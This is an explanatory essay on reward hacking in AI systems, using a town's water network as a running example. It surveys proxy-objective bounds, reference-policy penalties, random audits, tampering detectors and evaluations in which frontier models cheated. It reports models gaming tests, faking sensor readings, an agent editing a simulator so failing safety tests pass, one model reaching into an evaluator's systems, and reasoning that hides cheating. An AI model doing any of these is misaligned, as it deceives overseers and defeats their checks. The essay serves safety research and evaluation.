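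In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) think designers choose a proxy because it matches the objective in the situations they have in mind, which usually come from some familiar way of behaving. The paper therefore requires only that the proxy and the objective have a correlation r above 0 across the states and actions that a reference policy visits, and lets the two differ by any amount elsewhere.

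One example is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The objective is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, commuting time falls as average speed rises. A policy trained on the proxy alone learned to park the automated cars across the motorway's on-ramps. The cars on the motorway then moved freely, while the ones behind the blockage never arrived. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps this way, so ordinary traffic provides no evidence about how well speed measures success when they are blocked.

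To measure how far a policy strays from familiar situations, Laidlaw and colleagues use its *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time that it spends taking action a in state s:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γᵗ · 1 if the policy is in s and takes a at time t, otherwise 0]

The shares add up to 1. Averaging a reward with these shares as weights gives (1 − γ) times the policy's return. The *χ² divergence* (chi-squared) between a new policy and the reference policy is

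χ² = Σ μ_new(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1

The χ² divergence is 0 when the new policy and the reference policy have the same occupancy measure. When there are only two conditions, and the reference policy spends 10 per cent of its time in one of them while the new policy spends 25 per cent there, χ² is 0.25. If those shares are 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent, it is 9.8. If the new policy reaches any condition the reference policy never reaches, it is infinite.

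### The worst case for a given proxy gain

Suppose the designer rescales both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The objective R is then the sum of a part that follows the proxy R̃ and a part that doesn't:

R = r · R̃ + √(1 − r²) · Z

Here Z also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and under the reference policy it is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let w be μ_new / μ_ref, the factor by which the new policy visits each state and action more or less often. Switching policies changes the average of any reward by the reference policy's average of (w − 1) times that reward. If the proxy's average rises by g, then

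gain in the objective = r · g + √(1 − r²) · E_ref[(w − 1) · Z]

The average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy is exactly χ². Changes in visits that follow the proxy account for g² of it, which leaves χ² − g² for all other changes. In the worst case, these all go towards situations where Z is low. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last average is then −√(χ² − g²), so

gain in the objective ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

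With r = 0.8 and g = 0.5, this is 0.4 − 0.6 × √0.05, or about 0.27, when χ² = 0.3, and about −0.12 when χ² = 1. The proxy has improved by the same amount in both cases, but the policy that strayed further may have made things worse. If the true share of households with safe water varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.02, the first figure means a gain of at least 5 households and the second means a possible loss of about 2.

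Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) prove this bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Laidlaw and colleagues had proved a looser one, (g − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r, which gives 0.21 and −0.125 in the two cases. When g is positive, both bounds reach zero at χ² = g² / (1 − r²), which is about 0.69 here. They therefore guarantee that a policy beats the reference policy in exactly the same cases, and the newer bound only gives a better estimate of the margin.

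The town would have trouble using either bound. To estimate r, it must measure the true objective on a sample of days under the engineers' existing schedule, which means testing many taps. The divergence is also hard to estimate, because it covers the whole state, including the hidden parts. Suppose the system cuts the pressure at night in streets without sensors, and bacteria enter the pipes there. The readings look the same as before, so a divergence calculated from them stays small. The divergence of part of the state is never larger than that of the whole, so relying on sensors can make the system look safer than it is.

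### Penalising distance from a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues turn their bound into a training objective, the proxy return minus λ√χ². The recommended λ, based on their theory, is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. Because χ² cannot be calculated directly in a large environment, they train a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell the two policies' visits apart, and estimate w from its outputs.

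RLHF already uses a similar penalty, but it compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state, and it uses the *KL divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between them, rather than χ². Going from the first of the two examples above to the second multiplies χ² by about 39, but multiplies the KL divergence of the same shares by only about 4, from 0.09 to 0.37. Small differences in action can also add up to a large difference in where a policy ends up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment with a proxy that counts the cost of insulin, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

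The table gives the median score on the true objective over five training runs. Higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
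| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty did worse than the reference policy, and every policy trained with the χ² penalty did better. In the pandemic task, where the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, the improvement was small compared with what training on the objective achieved, as expected when a policy stays close to a mediocre reference. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the objective, and penalising actions is the same as penalising occupancy because each answer is a single action. The difference between the two penalties was small in this task.

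These scores are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true objective to choose the strength of each penalty, and a designer who could do that would have less need for a proxy.

### Training against the worst objective

Liu and colleagues maximise their own bound directly. This is a max–min problem, in which the system chooses a policy and an imaginary opponent then chooses the worst objective for that policy among those that have correlation r with the proxy. They also found that the earlier method trained its discriminator too little, so the policy still visited situations that the reference policy never reached. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced those visits and improved worst-case performance, even with the old penalty.

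In a variant, the opponent can choose only weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic task. The designer can then see which weights would hurt the policy most, and therefore which flaws in the proxy matter. This variant did best when the worst-case objective used the features it had trained with, but it lost its advantage when the objective included others, so features that the designer has left out are still a problem.

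On the traffic, pandemic, glucose and chatbot tasks, the new policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method and competitive returns on the true objective. The worst-case comparison favours the new policies because it uses the measure they were trained on. It also omits any run that reached states the reference policy never visits, where the worst case has no limit. Liu and colleagues report the time each policy spent in those states separately. A fairer test used 1,000 objectives drawn at random from those that fit the assumed correlation. The basic max–min policy had the highest average return and the lowest variance across a wide range of correlations in both tasks tested.

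They had no principled way to choose r, so they tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return: 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both tomatoes and the chatbot. This avoids using the hidden objective, but it doesn't estimate the real correlation. If the real correlation in the glucose task were 0.5, the guarantee calculated for 0.9 would not hold.

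### Reading the written reward as evidence

Both a reference policy and the situations the designer had in mind when writing the proxy give information about where the proxy can be trusted. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Abbeel, Russell and Dragan proposed *inverse reward design*, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants instead of as the objective itself. The reward is good evidence in the situations it was written for. In other situations, the system should stay uncertain about the objective and act cautiously.

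Suppose the town's designer wrote a reward that doesn't mention lead, and the system starts with a probability of 0.5 that lead matters. If the designer wrote the reward for streets with no lead pipes, the probability stays at 0.5, because designers would leave lead out whether or not they cared about it. If the designer wrote it for streets with many lead pipes, the omission is evidence that lead doesn't matter. A designer who cared about lead might forget it one time in ten, while one who didn't care would always leave it out. The probability therefore falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.09.

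Now the system can also use an old lead main. This is worth 0.98 if lead doesn't matter and 0.50 if it does, while the present route is worth 0.90 either way. If the probability that lead matters is 0.5, the lead main is worth 0.74 on average, so the system keeps the present route. If the probability is 0.09, the lead main is worth about 0.94, so the system switches. A more cautious system that maximised the worst case would keep the present route in both cases. The same written reward therefore leads to different behaviour, depending on where its author expected it to apply.

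The designer still has to list "lead matters" as a possibility and model how people write rewards. That model could easily be wrong. Booth and colleagues found that even trained people often write rewards that produce the wrong policy, so a system that assumed its designer had chosen the numbers carefully would infer too much from them.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses a simpler kind of caution. The system estimates the value of each action with several networks and collects several people's ratings of it. It then chooses the action with the highest

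μ / (1 + λ(α · σₘ + β · σₕ))

where μ is the average estimated value, σₘ is the disagreement among the networks, σₕ is the disagreement among the raters, and λ, α and β are settings. With λ, α and β all equal to 1, an action worth 0.95 with a total disagreement of 0.30 scores 0.73. One worth 0.90 with a disagreement of 0.05 scores 0.86, so the system prefers it.

Singha tested this with three simulated raters in a grid that had a goal worth 10 and three trap squares that gave a misleading reward of 4. In the last 100 episodes, the system entered traps 274 times, compared with about 4,290 for a standard learner, a reduction of 93.6 per cent. Its average reward was only 1.23. Singha describes this as intentional, because the system gives up the traps' reward, but such a low average also suggests that it seldom reached the goal.

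When values are negative, the formula can make the system prefer the more uncertain of two bad options. Dividing −10 by 2 gives −5, which is higher than a −6 with no uncertainty. Singha's result that uncertainty lowers the score applies only to positive values. The method also assumes that disagreement is high wherever the reward is wrong, which fails if all the raters rely on the same sensor log. A distance penalty doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but it discourages unfamiliar behaviour even when everyone would agree that it is good.

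### The information needed for a safe proxy

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a very capable system with a fixed objective must be limited in some way. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system brought them about. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The danger comes from the agent's competence, because a less able agent could not get such changes accepted.

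In their model, a robot with random, untrained behaviour falls over and does little harm, but a highly capable robot that pursues a random goal rearranges the world into something nobody wants. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots.

The argument is easiest to follow as a ranking. The designer ranks outcomes in advance, without knowing which ones are possible. The agent learns which are possible and brings about the highest-ranked of those. If each outcome has a 1 per cent chance of being possible, the agent will go through about 100 entries on average before it finds one. It isn't enough for the designer to put one safe outcome at the top, because roughly the first 100 must be safe. In the simple version of the model, where each outcome is either safe (1) or unsafe (0), the theorem is

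information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) · [v · log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here p is the chance that any one outcome is possible, q is the share of outcomes that are safe, and v is the required probability of a safe result. The information is the number of bits the proxy contains about the true objective. The general theorem has the same form, with p replaced by the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

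With p = 0.01, q = 0.001 and v = 0.9, the part in square brackets is 8.5 and the total is 850 bits, or about 100 characters of text. If p is one in a billion, the total is 8.5 billion bits, or about a gigabyte. Neither amount is impractical. Marklund and colleagues reach an impractically large total because they estimate that specifying one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

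That estimate seems too high. The formula counts the bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, not to describe one in full. This would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe. Safe outcomes might be that rare if the outcomes are raw recordings, since almost all possible recordings are noise. But a system that has already learned what the ordinary world looks like doesn't need its designer to exclude the noise.

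The theorem rules out this kind of prior knowledge by assuming that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one gives no information about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with identical rewards. They argue that the answer hardly changes, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That is plausible for near-copies, but much less so for a broad group such as "everyone has safe water", which a town can achieve in many ways. If a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being possible, the chance that at least one is possible is 99.996 per cent, and the requirement falls from 850 bits to 8.5.

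The theorem shows how the amount of information needed depends on p and q, but not that real proxies need an impractical amount. The paper's claim that its results cover any objective from current industrial methods is too strong unless those methods meet the conditions those results depend on. Systems that stop learning before deployment may not be maximising an objective, and Marklund and colleagues leave that case to later work.

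### How much optimisation is enough

Their other main result supports limits on optimisation more directly. They consider a system that chooses among policies to maximise

λ · (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from a default mixture of policies)

The default mixture contains the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about this particular environment, and λ is the optimisation pressure. If the default policies sometimes differ in true value, then for any positive amount of information, there is some proxy with no more than that amount, and some positive λ, for which the system does better than the default. Marklund and colleagues call this theorem "Goldilocks' Law".

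In an invented example, the town's system starts by choosing at random among a million schedules. One in ten is good, and adds 1 percentage point to both the share of sensors with normal readings (the proxy) and the share of households with safe water (the objective). Only one schedule sends treated water just past the sensors, which raises the proxy by 3 points and lowers the objective by 20. The rest change nothing. Under the formula, each schedule's probability is proportional to e^(λ × its proxy gain).

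| λ | Average proxy gain | Chance of the sensor trick | Average gain in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0001% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.002% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.3% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 2.5% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 17% | −2.7 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 99.98% | −20.0 |

The best λ is near 3, but the proxy keeps rising after that point, so the town can't find the best λ without measuring the objective. The theorem doesn't help find it, because it proves only that a suitable λ exists. The improvement it guarantees may also be tiny. The example also shows why χ² gives earlier warning than KL. At λ = 3, the trick contributes about 7.7 to the sum in χ² but only 0.02 to the KL divergence.

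Stopping training early is another way to limit optimisation. Either way, the town gives up some benefit. Without the sensor trick in the list of schedules, a λ of 10 would be better than 3.

### Revising the reward

The obvious reply is that the reward doesn't have to be settled in advance, because engineers can change it when they discover the sensor trick. Marklund and colleagues agree that people can usually correct a particular failure once they have identified it. As a remedy, they propose that the system keep learning what people prefer. It could learn from the designer's comments on its behaviour, from asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and from evidence in the environment of what people want. Marklund and colleagues don't analyse how well this would work.

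In their model, asking first helps a great deal. The system can present only the possible outcomes, so the designer doesn't have to rank the impossible ones. If one in 1,000 possible outcomes is safe, the system needs about 1,000 yes-or-no answers on average to find a safe one. Nearly all the answers are "no", so they carry only about 11 bits in total, compared with 850 for a ranking written in advance. Answering 1,000 questions is still a lot of work, but a system that could generalise from earlier answers would need fewer.

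Asking afterwards is riskier, because the town has to survive each failure to learn from it. If each flaw has a 5 per cent chance of causing irreversible harm before anyone corrects it, the town has only a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten flaws without such harm. Revision also requires the system to accept correction, and one of the designs that Everitt and colleagues studied avoided it. People can also correct only what they notice. The engineers would discover a burst main within hours, but lead in an untested house might go unnoticed for years, so the town has most reason to keep optimisation weak where its measurements are poorest.

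## Checking the proxy against the objective during use

The town can't tell from the proxy alone when it has stopped tracking the objective, because the town's sensors gave the same readings whether or not a main was contaminated. The town needs a measurement closer to the objective, such as a laboratory test of tap water. It can afford only a few of these tests, and it should keep the results out of training. If the system is rewarded for passing the tests, it may learn to pass them without making the water safe.

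### Auditing taps at random

Suppose the town draws 60 of its 1,000 taps by lot, tests the water at each and finds nothing wrong. If 5 per cent of all taps were unsafe, the probability of this result would be

(1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

The town can therefore rule out an unsafe rate above 5 per cent at about 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 clean taps, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. As a rule of thumb, n clean taps rule out rates above 3/n. These figures assume a town with very many taps. With only 1,000 taps, about 260 tests are enough for the 1 per cent limit, but the number needed for the 5 per cent limit hardly changes.

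If all 60 audited taps pass, almost 50 households could still be drinking unsafe water. When the true failure rate is 1 per cent, an audit of this size finds no failures 55 per cent of the time, so it is poor at detecting a small cluster, although it is good at detecting widespread problems. A single failure among the 60 raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 5 per cent to 7.7 per cent.

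The town should test randomly chosen taps rather than the 50 that already have sensors. The system trained on those sensors' readings, so its policy is most likely to look better than it is at those taps. If the system sends freshly treated water past the sensors while 200 other households get stale water, even a perfectly accurate laboratory could test all 50 sensor taps every day and never find a failure. A random audit of 60 taps would miss the problem less than once in half a million attempts. The town should also choose the taps after the system has set its valves for the day, because a system that had the list earlier could flush those pipes first.

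An audit applies only to the policy that was running when the samples were taken. Sixty clean taps under each of five successive policies don't add up to a 300-tap audit of the fifth, because the fifth may treat the pipes differently. The town has to start the count again whenever it retrains the system. Even for a single policy, an audit in the first week can't detect corrosion that takes a year to develop.

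Repeating audits makes it more likely that an unsafe policy will eventually pass by chance. Suppose the town retrains after every failed audit and deploys the first policy that passes. If every policy leaves 5 per cent of taps unsafe, each has a 4.6 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes in 15 attempts is about half. The audit has then become part of the training process, even though it isn't in the reward. The town can reduce this risk by using a larger sample for each new attempt and by keeping a record of the failures.

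### Comparing with the reference policy

An unsafe rate of 5 per cent may be better or worse than the rate under the engineers' old schedule. To find out, the town can keep the old schedule in some randomly chosen districts and audit taps in both groups of districts. Comparing the groups also separates the effect of the new policy from that of a flood or a hot summer, which would affect every district. If the sensor readings are better under the new policy but the audited taps are worse, the town has found reward hacking.

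The comparison needs more tests than a simple limit does. The town must test about 590 taps under each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe rate from 2 to 5 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would have to spread these tests over many weeks. Even 590 may be too few if neighbouring taps tend to fail together.

In software, the more resource-intensive check on the proxy can be a stricter set of tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) counts a program as a confirmed hack only if it contains one of three known tricks for fooling the tests, passes the ordinary tests and fails the strict ones. It requires both a trick and a strict-test failure because the code containing the trick may never run, the program may be correct despite the trick, and a program can fail the strict tests for unrelated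 reasons.

This rule rarely mislabels a program as a hack, but it undercounts hacks. Suppose 100 programs pass the ordinary tests, and 20 of them fail the strict ones. If 15 of those 20 contain a known trick, the rule counts 15 hacks. The other five may not be hacks, or they may use a trick that isn't on the list.

### Telling real successes from faked readings

The town can't send a tester to every tap every day, but it can easily measure things like chlorine, pressure and the number of complaints. When all of these measurements are good, the engineers want to know whether the water is good or something has made the measurements look good. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the same problem with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts very accurately what the cameras in the vault will show, and the task is to distinguish predictions in which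 the diamond stays from those in which someone tampers with the cameras.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a test for language models. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector doesn't get during training. In a *trusted* set, people understand the situation well enough to know that the measurements are right. In a larger *untrusted* set, some examples have all positive measurements even though the true answer is no. The detector has to separate these fake positives from the real ones.

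The score, called the AUROC or AUC, is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Dataset | Measurements | Faked success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs about a diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents of the vault | The diamond is gone, but decoys or altered code give the right readings | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
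| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks | The AI deceives the auditor | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | Three properties of the edited text | Unrelated edits produce the same properties | Two methods beat the baselines |
| Programs with test cases | Whether each test passes | The program passes but is wrong | The baselines did better than the special methods |

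In the diamond dataset, 40 per cent of the untrusted training examples were real positives and 10 per cent were fake positives, so anyone who believed the measurements whenever they were all positive would be wrong one time in five.

The method that did best on the stories learns from failed tampering. When some measurements are positive and others negative, something unusual has probably happened. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where every measurement was positive. In the town, training on a day with normal chlorine, normal pressure and many complaints could help the classifier detect tampering on a day without complaints. If the system never failed at tampering, there would be no such days to train on.

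Roger and colleagues compared every method with a model trained on the true answers, which served as a ceiling. They write that no method came close to this ceiling in the diamond results, but their summary table shows four that did. They also used the true answers to decide which methods to present, which a designer facing real tampering couldn't do.

Researchers doing this work hope that tampering is easier to detect than a supervisor's errors in general, for which no method has been found that reliably helps. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* bases that hope on the structure of the problem. Since 2023, researchers have made progress on the related task of *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which looks for cases where a model reaches its answer through an unusual internal process. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*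 (2026) tests this on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in training to make a model misbehave. On one standard image dataset, its best method scored an average of 0.975 across seven attacks, compared with 0.931 for the best older method. That is a real improvement, but detecting a planted trigger in an image classifier is very different from detecting that a water system has found a new way to falsify its sensor readings.

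### How often current models cheat

The best evidence on reward hacking in large models comes from programming and computer security, because researchers in those fields can often check what a model actually did. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models tasks that involve tools and counts how often they exploit a weakness in the evaluation. The rates ran from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the difference between the two DeepSeek models as suggestive evidence about training in one model family, which seems right for a single pair.

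Like a clean audit, an observed rate of 0 doesn't rule out exploits. If a model exploited nothing in 300 runs, its true rate could still be close to 1 per cent, and the rate could be higher on other tasks.

Newer models do cheat. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, cheating means breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. All five models tested attempted it in security tasks, and nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, each from 475 runs:

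| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs are independent, each rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 to 3 percentage points. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is therefore probably real, but the order of the three GPT models could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of training matter a lot. It also regards the rates as lower bounds, because a language model did the counting and may have missed cases.

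One of AISI's tasks was impossible by mistake. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A designer should expect more cheating when a task can't be completed honestly, and a proxy can easily require something impossible without anyone noticing.

Short tests can also miss cheating that appears later. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) places known loopholes in simple games, so that a program can check whether a model used them. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often needed several games to discover that they could get at the hidden solution. After using it once, they were much more likely to use it again. This may simply be because a model that remembers where the solution is no longer has to search for it. Whatever the reason, a test that ends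 after one game would underestimate how often a system that runs for months cheats.

Exploit rates from different studies are hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that a report state the number of independent runs, what counts as one case, who decides that something was an exploit and by what rule, and whether the model could inspect the tests. The report should also state whether the behaviour continues after someone closes the loophole.

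### Detecting cheating automatically

Asking the model is the easiest check, but it works badly. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of cheating cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87 per cent of cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

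A separate detector can read the whole record of a run. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network on records from programming tasks. On 690 new records it reached an AUC of 0.947 and caught 83 per cent of hacks while raising false alarms on 5 per cent of honest runs. A large language model acting as judge caught 71 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, and Belenky and colleagues estimate that the judge costs roughly ten thousand times as much per run.

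Both kinds of detector depend heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed it, their detector caught only 9 per cent of hacks. A version trained on actions alone caught 23 per cent. Without the reasoning, the share of hacks caught by language-model judges on the original, larger dataset fell from 62 to 44 per cent. The version trained on actions alone mostly missed hacks made up of steps that honest programmers also take, such as listing and reading files. The hacks in this dataset came from agents that researchers had told to cheat, so spontaneous cheating may look different.

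*HACKTRACE* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.997 for a detector that monitors a model as it writes code and adds 8 milliseconds of overhead. The detector was trained on both successful and failed attempts to cheat, so it can flag an attempt without waiting for a suspicious test pass. The paper also uses the detector's output as a penalty during reinforcement learning and finds that cheating falls while the detector stays accurate. This is encouraging, but a detector used in the reward becomes part of the proxy, so the designer needs a different check to find what it misses.

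An accurate detector can still raise mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. For example, suppose a detector catches 83 per cent of hacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of runs without one. If 100 of 1,000 runs contain a hack, it raises 83 correct alarms and 45 false ones. If only 10 do, it raises about 8 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so about six in seven alarms are false. The detector is most useful for choosing which runs get a time-consuming inspection, provided that people also inspect some of the others at random.

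### When detected cheating changes the score

Finding the cheating doesn't settle what to do with the result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tries to measure a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs:

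| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

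The town would face the same choice if all 60 audited samples were clean but it then discovered that the system had flushed 12 of the pipes just before the tester arrived. Counting the 12 as passes gives an upper limit of about 5 per cent on the unsafe rate. Leaving them out gives a limit of about 6 per cent, which holds only if the system chose those pipes for reasons unrelated to their condition. Counting them as failures gives an estimated unsafe rate of 20 per cent. The sensible course is to retest those 12 taps without warning. METR couldn't do this so simply, because the model might have cheated again.

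METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup, but in AISI's tests GPT-5.4 cheated at least as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organizations used different tasks, and METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect the rate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents in another evaluation had put a lot of effort into figuring out how its scorer worked.

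### Revising the reward after a failed audit

When a policy fails an audit, the town should first go back to the reference policy, since finding the cause may take weeks. The engineers can then change the reward or forbid the action responsible, retrain, and audit the new policy with a fresh sample of taps. If they reused the old taps, they might fix the water only there.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues expect reward hacking to remain hard to remove when developers use very large amounts of reinforcement learning. They recommend attacking the training environments to find loopholes in advance and monitoring the records of training runs. Since some hacking will still get through, they also recommend methods that limit its effects on the model's other behaviour.

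Revising the reward can make a system look better than it is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system and its evaluator, each adapting to the other, can settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Suppose the water system has ten ways to improve its readings without improving the water, and the engineers' checks can detect seven. If the engineers penalise each one they find, the number of detected tricks falls from seven to none, but the three they can't detect stay in use. Their records would look the same if the system had stopped using all ten.

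METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. If later models showed much less bad behaviour, METR might become more concerned, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks that outsiders can't settle whether this has happened with tests before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

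### When nobody can measure the objective

All these checks depend on someone recognising a failure in at least some cases. The audit assumed that the laboratory test always detects unsafe water. If the test detects only half of unsafe taps, 60 clean results rule out rates above about 10 per cent instead of 5. If it detects one in ten, they rule out only rates above about 49 per cent.

The town can estimate this share by secretly adding lead to some of the samples it sends to the laboratory. The planted loopholes in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* serve the same purpose. But people can plant only the failures they have thought of. The trusted set in tampering detection has a similar weakness. If the engineers wrongly believe that water from old lead pipes is safe, they will put houses with those pipes in the trusted set, and the detector will learn to accept them.

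Adding instruments does not always help. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes hypothetical tiny machines that replace the objects in a room with copies and imitate the result of almost any experiment on them. No possible sensor would reveal this tampering. The town's solvent is undetectable even without such machines, so the laboratory could pass all 1,000 taps and the town would still know nothing about how many contain it.
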